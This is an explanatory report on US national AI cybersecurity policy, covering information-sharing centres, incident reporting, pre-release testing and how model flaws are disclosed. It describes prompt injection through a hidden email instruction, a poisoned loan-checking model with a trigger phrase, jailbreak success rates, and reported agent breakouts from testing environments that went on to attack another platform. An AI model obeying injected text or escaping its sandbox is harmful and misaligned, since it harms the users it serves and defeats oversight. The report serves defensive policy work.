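# National AI cybersecurity strategy: sharing information, responding to incidents and testing frontier models before release

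## What a national strategy for AI security has to deal with

A national AI cybersecurity strategy is a government's plan for protecting AI systems from attackers, and for protecting everyone else from attacks that AI makes easier. These plans focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them. Their programming skill also makes them good at breaking into computers. US policy moved from mandatory reporting to voluntary testing in under three years, and several of the institutions it relies on are new or unfinished.

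People use the phrase "AI security" for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

### Three problems under one name

Attackers can target the AI system itself. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a page by the US National Security Agency, defines AI security as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Data poisoning makes a model learn the wrong thing by planting false or booby-trapped examples in its training data. Prompt injection makes a model do the wrong thing. For example, suppose a company lets an AI assistant read and send its email. An outsider emails the company and hides a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads, so it may well send the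 invoices.

Theft of the model weights is worse. The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, so a thief who copies them has the model. A model's safeguards are its refusals of dangerous requests and the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusals with some further training.

A model flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, while a software vulnerability is a defect in ordinary software that an attacker can use. A programmer who knows about a vulnerability can usually correct the faulty lines and send out a patch, but nobody can identify the lines in a model that make it follow hidden instructions.

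AI has also become good at finding software vulnerabilities, which creates a risk even when nothing is wrong with the AI itself. In November 2026, Rob Karas of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian government networks, told a conference that his team had asked an AI to take a web application apart. The AI achieved remote code execution, meaning it could run its own commands on the target machine, and three testers with sixty years' combined experience could not work out how, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). One anecdote is little evidence of how often this happens. The worry is volume, since an AI that can examine one application can examine ten thousand, and someone must confirm each vulnerability and write a fix, which every user must then install. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the US government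 announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate this checking and repair, in July 2026 in response to the growing volume.

AI agents are models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, such as running programs and logging in to accounts. They sometimes enter systems that nobody told them to enter. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI and other firms later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. These incidents have no outside attacker, and the people who understand them best work for the company whose agent was responsible and have reasons to keep quiet.

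A single event can involve several of these problems. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had described Mythos as extremely adept at finding security flaws. According to Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026), the company believed that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" its public Fable model, or bypass its safeguards. If so, a flaw in the model had made a hacking ability available to people Anthropic meant to keep from using it. Each problem still needs its own remedy. Hardening an email assistant against hidden instructions does not protect a hospital that runs unpatched software, and neither hardening nor patching requires an AI company to disclose that its agent escaped.

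### The institutions

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but companies mostly deal with it by choice. The playbook that CISA (2025) released that January, for example, guides its industry partners on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The NSA is on the military side of government and runs the classified tests of how well models can hack.

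The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but does not enforce them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with the companies that make them. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the US government announced that CAISI would also examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. Both it and CAISI began as AI *safety*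 institutes and changed their names in 2025.

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, lets organisations in one sector warn each other about threats. A bank that spots a new kind of attack can alert its competitors within hours, without going through a regulator first. Technology companies have had such a centre for years. An AI-ISAC would do the same for threats to and from AI systems.

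### From a reporting duty to an action plan

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for the national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), specifically required results on finding software vulnerabilities and on writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

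Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but that number is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Companies had to share the results of their own tests with officials, but they did not have to hand over a model or wait for permission.

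President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A new order that week set up a way to purge whatever agencies had already done under the old one, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. It also led to the AI Action Plan, which the White House unveiled on 23 July 2025, as the House Science Committee (2026) recounted. Three requests in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) have shaped the debate since:

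1. An AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to establish it, together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, so that companies in every critical sector could share information about threats to AI.
2. AI incident response. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry so that the standards, procedures and portable equipment of response teams cover AI. CISA was to revise its playbooks for federal agencies, so that an agency's security chief consults its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI when an AI system is involved.
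3. Evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks. CAISI was to lead this in partnership with the developers, looking at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that American models lead the field, so their dangers are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* noted that the plan's key items were proposals, limited to tools that the federal government already had. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but expected the plan's value to depend on what agencies did with it. Slow progress on the proposed AI-ISAC supported this caution. More than six months after the plan's release, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date,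 according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, had questioned whether a new body was needed and suggested that the government might do better to use existing ones.

### How hacking ability changed the priorities

The Action Plan listed hacking among several dangers that might arrive "in the near future". Less than eleven months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is largely about hacking and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies thirty days to strengthen the defence of government networks and form the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It also required the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which suits a human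 criminal much better than an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Under a voluntary scheme in the order, the government can examine "covered frontier models" before release. The NSA designates models as covered if their hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The same section disclaims any licence or permit requirement.

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report, whereas participation in Trump's scheme under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. But the new order sets its threshold by measured hacking ability, which is a far closer guide to the danger than the count of operations used in the 2023 order. Biden's definition also named three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and evasion of human control. Trump's order covers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help to design a pathogen but hacked poorly.

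The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. It also lists the order's weaknesses: developers may decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money. The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it in the next year's budget.

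The priorities changed because frontier models had changed. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a statement quoted by Regan that these models would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". According to ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era*, they were especially concerned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack. Defenders need that time to install the patch.

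The June statement was a forecast, but by 30 November CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA gave no count. It observed that the attackers were using the same techniques as before against the same vulnerabilities, only faster and on more targets. The familiar precautions (prompt patching, fewer systems open to the internet, strong authentication) therefore still work, but organisations have less time to take them. Elastic, a company that sells security software, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

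The same ability helps whoever uses it first, and much of US policy follows from that. A defender is safer if it can run a powerful model over its own systems before criminals have anything comparable. This is the reason for having trusted partners, organisations that get early access to a restricted model, usually to find and repair their own weaknesses. Executive Order 14409 has CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. They need the help more than most, because large corporations already invest in security while, as Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told Regan, small and medium-sized businesses will be "like sitting ducks".

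Compulsion soon followed voluntary arrangements. Within three weeks of Trump's disclaimer about licensing, an order forced Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its models.

Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have been under orders from Trump to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official documents other than statutes. The new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean an AI that surpasses people at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out. So the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is its AI security centre under a new name, and the Super Intelligence Force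 that Trump put under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in October is an AI task force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. By then, leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. They have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026).

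### The tasks in order

A national strategy first has to get companies to share information about attacks, because an attack that one company has already seen is new to others. The next task is fixing defects. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a defect tells the product's maker privately and publishes it after there has been time for a fix. AI increases the number of defects found without adding people to fix them. Some attacks will succeed anyway, so organisations need a response plan that specifies who has the authority to switch off an AI system.

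After an AI incident, someone has to report it. An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system or uses one in an attack, or in which an AI system causes harm or enters other systems without permission. An AI company may be the only party that knows about an escaped agent, and a power company may fear a lawsuit if it admits to a break-in. On 12 November 2026, according to CNA, Trump's task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to come forward without legal consequences.

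Sharing, repair, response and reporting deal mostly with systems already in use, but testing can start earlier. In a pre-release evaluation, a government, or a body working for it, examines a model before the public can use it. Someone must then choose among options that include releasing the model to everyone, limiting it to trusted partners for a time, and holding it back. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

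## Setting up an information-sharing centre for AI threats

A company that has suffered an attack gains little by telling anyone, and it risks lawsuits and bad publicity if it does. People who design a sharing centre are mostly trying to change those incentives.

The United States has been trying to get companies to share warnings since 1998, when President Bill Clinton asked the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. There are now nearly thirty ISACs, for sectors such as health care and water.

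### The AI-ISAC so far

The AI-ISAC that the White House asked for in July 2025 would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out. This makes sense because a hospital and a power company may run the same AI model with the same flaw but belong to different ISACs, and the model's developer may belong to neither. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI Action Plan also recommended that the Department of Homeland Security publish guidance on fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems, and that agencies prioritize telling companies about the AI vulnerabilities they know of.

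In February 2026 a draft memo on setting up the centre was still circulating among agencies. Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that the government had "a couple of different options" to consider. As far as the public record shows, the department had not opened the centre by December 2026, seventeen months after the plan.

A private group in Florida already uses the name AI-ISAC. It advertised its launch webinar, with two former Homeland Security officials as speakers, in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), but did not present itself as the department's centre.

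Andersen said he wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". That is a fair reason to be careful, but waiting could also lead companies to set up their own sharing groups, and they formed two in the first half of 2026.

### Who runs it, and who may join

CISA is the obvious government host. It can compare reports from every sector, add what the intelligence agencies know and charge nothing. But a government can abruptly close its own forum. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and officials a place to discuss security risks in private. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025 with little explanation. Several industry representatives later said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

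An industry host avoids that problem. In May 2026 AT&T, Verizon and six other communications companies founded a nonprofit ISAC, although their sector already had one that CISA coordinates. The founders' security chiefs form the initial board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). Three months earlier JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and other large companies had launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, linked the launch to some operators' loss of faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help. By late November the Alliance had nearly 50 member companies, and chief executives from six more sectors had just joined.

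When industry hosts an information-sharing centre, its large founders write the rules, while a rural hospital or a small water utility has no seat on the board. An AI-ISAC run by AI developers would also have a conflict of interest, because the developers would decide how widely to share news about flaws in their own products.

A mixed model looks better to me than either extreme, but only if it is clearly defined, for example as an AI team employed by an existing ISAC, with CISA as a member and every other ISAC connected to it. This would be quicker to build than a new institution and harder for one administration to abolish, and it would avoid adding another channel to the many that already exist. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has already asked CISA to assess whether its "current mix of centralized and federated sharing methods" is the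 best approach and whether to retire some of them, according to MeriTalk.

Membership raises a similar trade-off. AI developers would probably talk most freely among themselves, but customers and outsiders often notice problems first, as independent researchers did with some of the agent breakouts of 2026. Foreign developers are a harder case because many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. A centre that excludes the developers of those models cannot easily warn them about a flaw, but admitting them would show a potential adversary what worries American defenders.

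Information-sharing schemes usually divide recipients into tiers. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which computers exchange warnings, has one stream for federal agencies, another for everyone who accepts its terms of use, and a third for outside organisations that sign a closer agreement. An AI-ISAC could likewise send warnings to everybody and technical details only to members it has vetted.

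### What members share, and how far it may travel

US law recognises two main kinds of material. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as the internet address from which an attacker is probing a network. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or limits an attack, such as a rule that blocks that address. For AI, an indicator might be the text of a hidden instruction that hijacks email assistants, or the digital fingerprint of a poisoned model file.

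Some AI threat reports are themselves dangerous, because anyone who receives a working jailbreak can use it and the developer may not have a reliable fix. Contributors therefore need to control who sees each report. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What it might cover |
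|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the meeting or on the message | The employee whose account an attacker used |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the recipient's organisation who need it | A working jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER | Those staff, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Products that contain a flawed model |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The fingerprint of a poisoned file |
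| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to replace the file |

WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, put TLP:CLEAR on *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a news item with nothing sensitive in it. TLP labels have no legal force of their own. A member that ignores them mainly risks losing the other members' trust and its place in the group.

Strict limits on who can see a report make contributors more willing to submit it, but leave fewer defenders able to act on it. The practical solution is to write two versions, a full one for the analysts and a short one for wider sharing that lists what to block.

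### Who pays

Automated Indicator Sharing costs CISA about $1 million a month. With 105 participants in 2024, that comes to roughly $114,000 per participant a year, although some participants are ISACs that can pass warnings on to their own members.

Public funding lets a centre serve organisations that could not afford a fee, but the funding can be withdrawn. CISA ended its funding for the ISAC that serves state and local governments in September 2025, and that centre began charging for membership. Fees give members more control but exclude some of the organisations that need help most. Charging by size, with a public subsidy for the smallest members, would prevent much of this exclusion. AI developers could also pay, since they profit from the models and there are few of them to bill, but they would then expect a say in what the centre publishes.

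### Legal protection for contributors

The 2015 information-sharing law, which lawyers call CISA 2015, predates the agency with the same initials. It protects companies from liability for sharing threat information under its terms, monitoring networks and taking defensive measures, as Mondaq explained. Some of that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to CNA.

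The law also has an antitrust exemption, so two rival banks can share information about an attacker without facing a charge of collusion. It preserves attorney-client privilege, keeps commercial information confidential when a company gives it to the government, and overrides conflicting state law, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). These protections apply to sharing information and don't excuse the poor security that let an attacker in.

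How well the law fits AI is less certain. The fingerprint of a booby-trapped model looks like an ordinary threat indicator, but a report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice probably doesn't qualify as one, because no one is attacking a computer system. Congress extended the law in early 2026 without changing its definitions, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) noted, so companies are applying wording that predates today's models.

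They also cannot count on the law staying in force. It expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then extended it to 30 September 2026, retroactively covering the gap. Another stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

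The lapses did less visible damage than industry had feared. During the first one, Andersen said that sharing continued because it was based on relationships and operational need, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the effect on actual sharing was limited. But the first lapse lasted only about six weeks, and companies had reason to expect a renewal. Andersen also called the law "core and critical" and worried about longer conversations with suppliers later. A new AI-ISAC would have no established relationships to rely on, so a lapse would probably harm it more than it harmed existing bodies. Industry associations have made a similar argument about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which they described as "fundamentally at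 risk" without the law.

### The channels that already exist

A company with an AI threat to report has several places to take it, and each leaves a gap.

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, is the closest thing to a standard procedure. About 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed to it, and CISA ran two exercises to practise responding to AI security incidents. Its checklist covers what the incident or vulnerability is, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects. A company can email this information to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments (Smith, 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*). According to CISA, the playbook also explains the legal protections and what the agency will do with a report. The whole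 process is voluntary, and providing a form and an email address doesn't by itself create a community whose members warn each other.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit incidents, and MITRE shares anonymised data with a group of trusted members. It considers contributors for membership, so a company that reports an incident may gain access to data about others. The scheme helps analysts learn from past attacks but is less suited to stopping an attack in progress.

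The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Under the agreement, developers can share information they would not make public, such as a jailbreak that probably works on all their models. But the agreement does not include the banks and hospitals that use those models. OpenAI is a member of the forum, yet it did not promptly tell the public about its agents' breakouts. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the other members sooner.

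ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for CIPAC, dates from July 2026. CISA manages it and approves its members. It has councils for individual sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that fit no single sector, and regions. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) described its job as giving structured advice to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). AI developers could plausibly form an industry council without waiting for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, DHS exempted the councils from the federal law on open advisory meetings, so members can talk in private.

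Companies wanted liability protection as well as private meetings. CIPAC's protections had let executives discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and ANCHOR-CI has none, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The department could have avoided this omission, since FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, had urged it five months earlier to explain how the new protections would compare with the old ones. The 2015 law still covers threat indicators that companies exchange, but a frank conversation about why a company's defences failed may go well beyond them. ANCHOR-CI also runs for only two years at a time, which gives companies little assurance after the sudden end of CIPAC.

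### Whether sharing works

There is surprisingly little data on how many attacks the sector ISACs have prevented. Their survival for more than two decades suggests that members find them worth the effort. According to Mondaq, an early review by several agencies' inspectors general judged sharing under the 2015 law adequate despite barriers. Wiley Rein credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US telecommunications networks, after which the United States passed information to 80 other countries. But this is a law firm's account, and it can't show what would have happened without the law.

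Participants in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent, according to The Record's account of a 2024 audit by the Homeland Security inspector general. The inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. DHS OIG's follow-up, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), added later figures.

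| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because one federal agency stopped sharing, after having shared about 9 million items. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* also attributed part of the drop to a federal partner's withdrawal. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March of that year and supplied more than 4 million items to each of two streams, so everyone else together supplied fewer than 2.3 million.

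A high count doesn't show that sharing works, because attackers can change an internet address in minutes and stale addresses are of no use to members. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in the quality of the information, even though participation was still growing in 2019 and 2020. The private participants who gave feedback for the 2025 report found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave any. An AI-ISAC should measure how many members changed something after a warning and how long it took them.

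### Free-riding, secrecy and delay

Free-riding means using other people's warnings without contributing any. It does harm when hardly anyone contributes. Extra readers do little harm in themselves, since a warning stays useful however many people read it. Legal protection and anonymity make contributing less risky, and MITRE's offer of membership rewards it. CISA began a new recruitment strategy in September 2024, and participation recovered slightly that year, though it is too early to credit the strategy.

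The private platform that revived the 2024 figures is a model for a more promising remedy. It passes on indicators as its customers contribute data, so those customers don't each have to connect to the government's system. Cloud companies that host AI models could share information about poisoned files and hijacked accounts in a similar way, if their customers agreed. But the centre would then depend heavily on a few large contributors, which is the weakness the inspector general criticised.

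Over-classification happens when a warning is classified too highly to reach the people who need it. When CISA's analysts take an indicator from a classified report, they give it the same classification as the source. The inspector general found that CISA was following the rules, so the problem is the rules themselves. CISA has tried to help by granting security clearances, and 1,991 people in the private sector held active ones in 2024, up from 1,819 a year earlier. But an executive with a clearance can't share classified information with engineers who lack one. It is usually more useful to remove the details of how the government learned of a threat and release the information defenders need to block it. Trade secrecy at AI companies creates a similar problem, and the same approach would help.

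Computers can pass on an indicator within seconds, but warnings arrive late because a person must first decide to send them, and that person may want to finish the investigation and consult a lawyer. Sending a short notice on the first day and the details later avoids much of the delay. The early notice will sometimes be wrong, so the centre has to make corrections easy and unembarrassing.

### A poisoned model at a bank

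Suppose a bank downloads a free model to check scanned loan documents. Someone has poisoned the model so that it accepts any document containing a certain odd phrase as genuine. An engineer at the bank notices that three forged payslips the model approved all contain the same phrase.

By noon the bank has switched the model off, kept a copy and computed the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It knows the model is compromised but not whether anyone else has it. A lawyer confirms that the 2015 law is in force and removes the customers' names from the evidence. If the law had lapsed that week, the lawyer might have held the report back.

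At three o'clock the bank sends a report to FS-ISAC and CISA, using the playbook's checklist. It marks the full report TLP:AMBER+STRICT and attaches a TLP:GREEN summary with the hash, the download page and advice to stop using the file. The summary leaves out the odd phrase, because a dishonest reader could use it to defraud another bank.

FS-ISAC circulates the summary on Tuesday morning without naming the bank. Its members learn that the file is dangerous but not how to trigger it. Two of them find the same hash on their systems and tell FS-ISAC, and the first bank learns only then that there were other victims.

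CISA links the case to a hospital's report, the previous Friday, of strange approvals in its billing system. Neither FS-ISAC nor the hospital's own ISAC knew about both cases. CISA wants to send the hospital the odd phrase so that it can test its system, but the label forbids this without the bank's permission, which takes until Wednesday to get. The hospital then confirms that it has the same model. CISA also alerts the platform that hosts the file, which removes it and discovers that an intruder had used the original author's password to replace a harmless version. The author, whose name has been on the poisoned model for weeks, is the last person directly involved to find out.

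On Thursday CISA publishes a TLP:CLEAR warning. Small companies that belong to no ISAC learn of the problem for the first time. The warning also alerts the attacker, who can alter the file slightly and upload it elsewhere under a new hash. Some companies will also have trained the poisoned model further on their own data, which changes its hash. Searching for the original hash won't find these copies, so the companies will discover the problem only if they kept a record of where their model came from.

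## Reporting flaws in AI models themselves

The poisoned model at the bank was an easy case because the flaw was in one file, and anyone could search for that file's hash. Most model flaws are harder to isolate. A researcher may find a prompt that sometimes gets past a chatbot's refusals, even though nobody has tampered with the model. The system for reporting software vulnerabilities has no obvious place for that discovery.

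### Why the software catalogue fits badly

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue that gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number, so that people at different companies know they mean the same defect. Approved organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), every record must name at least one affected product and should list the repaired versions, although a record can appear before a repair exists.

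Some AI problems fit this format well. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists a prompt injection vulnerability in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code. It affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can check which version is running and upgrade.

A jailbreak of the underlying model may work only some of the time, so one bad answer proves little. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), an early proposal for a separate reporting process, treats statistical validity as a basic difference between model issues and ordinary software defects. The same prompt may also work on several companies' models. CVE's rules give products one number if they share the vulnerable code and normally separate numbers if they don't, so a prompt that defeats five companies' models could get five numbers with no visible connection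 between them.

Flaws in models are also harder to fix completely. A developer can add a filter or retrain the model to refuse, but either change may only make the attack succeed less often. UK AISI found that safeguards were improving but that it could still bypass them in every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly.

The CVE rules forbid rejecting a report solely because the technology is AI. But they also advise against counting a bypass of a detection system as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A safety filter is much like a detection system, so a bypass is less likely to be catalogued if the developer's claims for the filter are vague than if they are precise. This gives developers a bad incentive to keep their claims vague.

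CVE's AI working group has tried to define more clearly which AI flaws qualify for a CVE entry. According to the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that prompt injection generally qualifies when it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, but not when it merely evades detection. The group later drafted a playbook and told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

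NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes its case by comparing a model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's commands to its database, the flaw is in the website, because the database is running queries as designed. NVIDIA views a model that responds to a hostile prompt the same way, and argues that a CVE number would only restate that models in general are susceptible. It allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned.

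This is a reasonable argument for keeping most jailbreaks out of CVE, but a poor one for leaving them unreported. A company that rents a model can add filters around it but usually can't retrain it. If a developer trained a model to refuse a request and it complies, the model isn't working as designed.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems, and NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goal, such as corrupting a model's output or extracting private data. Both help people describe attacks consistently, but neither assigns an identifying number to a particular flaw in a particular model or tracks its repair. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* sets out the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for models, but describes the idea as largely untested.

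### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions it should withhold. The prompt works in 12 of 50 attempts on Model A and in 3 of 50 on another company's Model B.

The researcher first has to make the result reproducible by starting a new conversation for every attempt, recording the settings and asking a colleague to repeat the test from the notes. The researcher also has to make the same request without the attack prompt, because if the model complies anyway, the prompt isn't the cause. An expert should check whether the answers are correct, since useless instructions are less dangerous than accurate ones.

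A flaw report has to identify the model precisely. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that a useful report includes the model's version, how the reporter reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the reporter's location, which can determine the relevant law. Most forms either covered only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the flaw was already public, but only two of the forms included that question.

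Next comes the success rate. Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate, so the report should include the number of attempts and a range.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12 of 50 (24%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the true rate | 14% to 37% | 2% to 16% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten tries, at the measured rate | 94% | 46% |

If the two models were equally weak, a gap at least this wide would appear only about 2 percent of the time, so Model A is probably weaker. But Model B isn't safe either, because an attacker who tries ten times has nearly a 50 percent chance of success if each attempt is independent.

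A flaw's severity depends not only on the success rate but also on what harm the answers make possible, how much skill the attacker needs, and whether the prompt works for many kinds of dangerous request. Developers often grade reports by unpublished criteria, and a flaw that one considers critical may be of little interest to another, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic has published a common severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. For other jailbreaks, the researcher should send both companies the same description of the possible harm, so that Model B's developer doesn't dismiss the flaw because a 6 percent success rate sounds low.

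The researcher then has to find everyone else the flaw affects, which includes testing other companies' models, where their terms allow it, and looking for products built on Models A and B. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a researcher who tells only Model A's developer can't assume that Model B's developer will learn of the flaw.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to reduce this work. The researcher states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and these answers determine the later questions. Six fields are compulsory, compared with 15 of the 53 on MITRE ATLAS's form. The tool produces one machine-readable report, and the researcher chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it. The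 tool's definition of a flaw draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, and covers safety problems as well as security ones, including those that have not yet hurt anyone.

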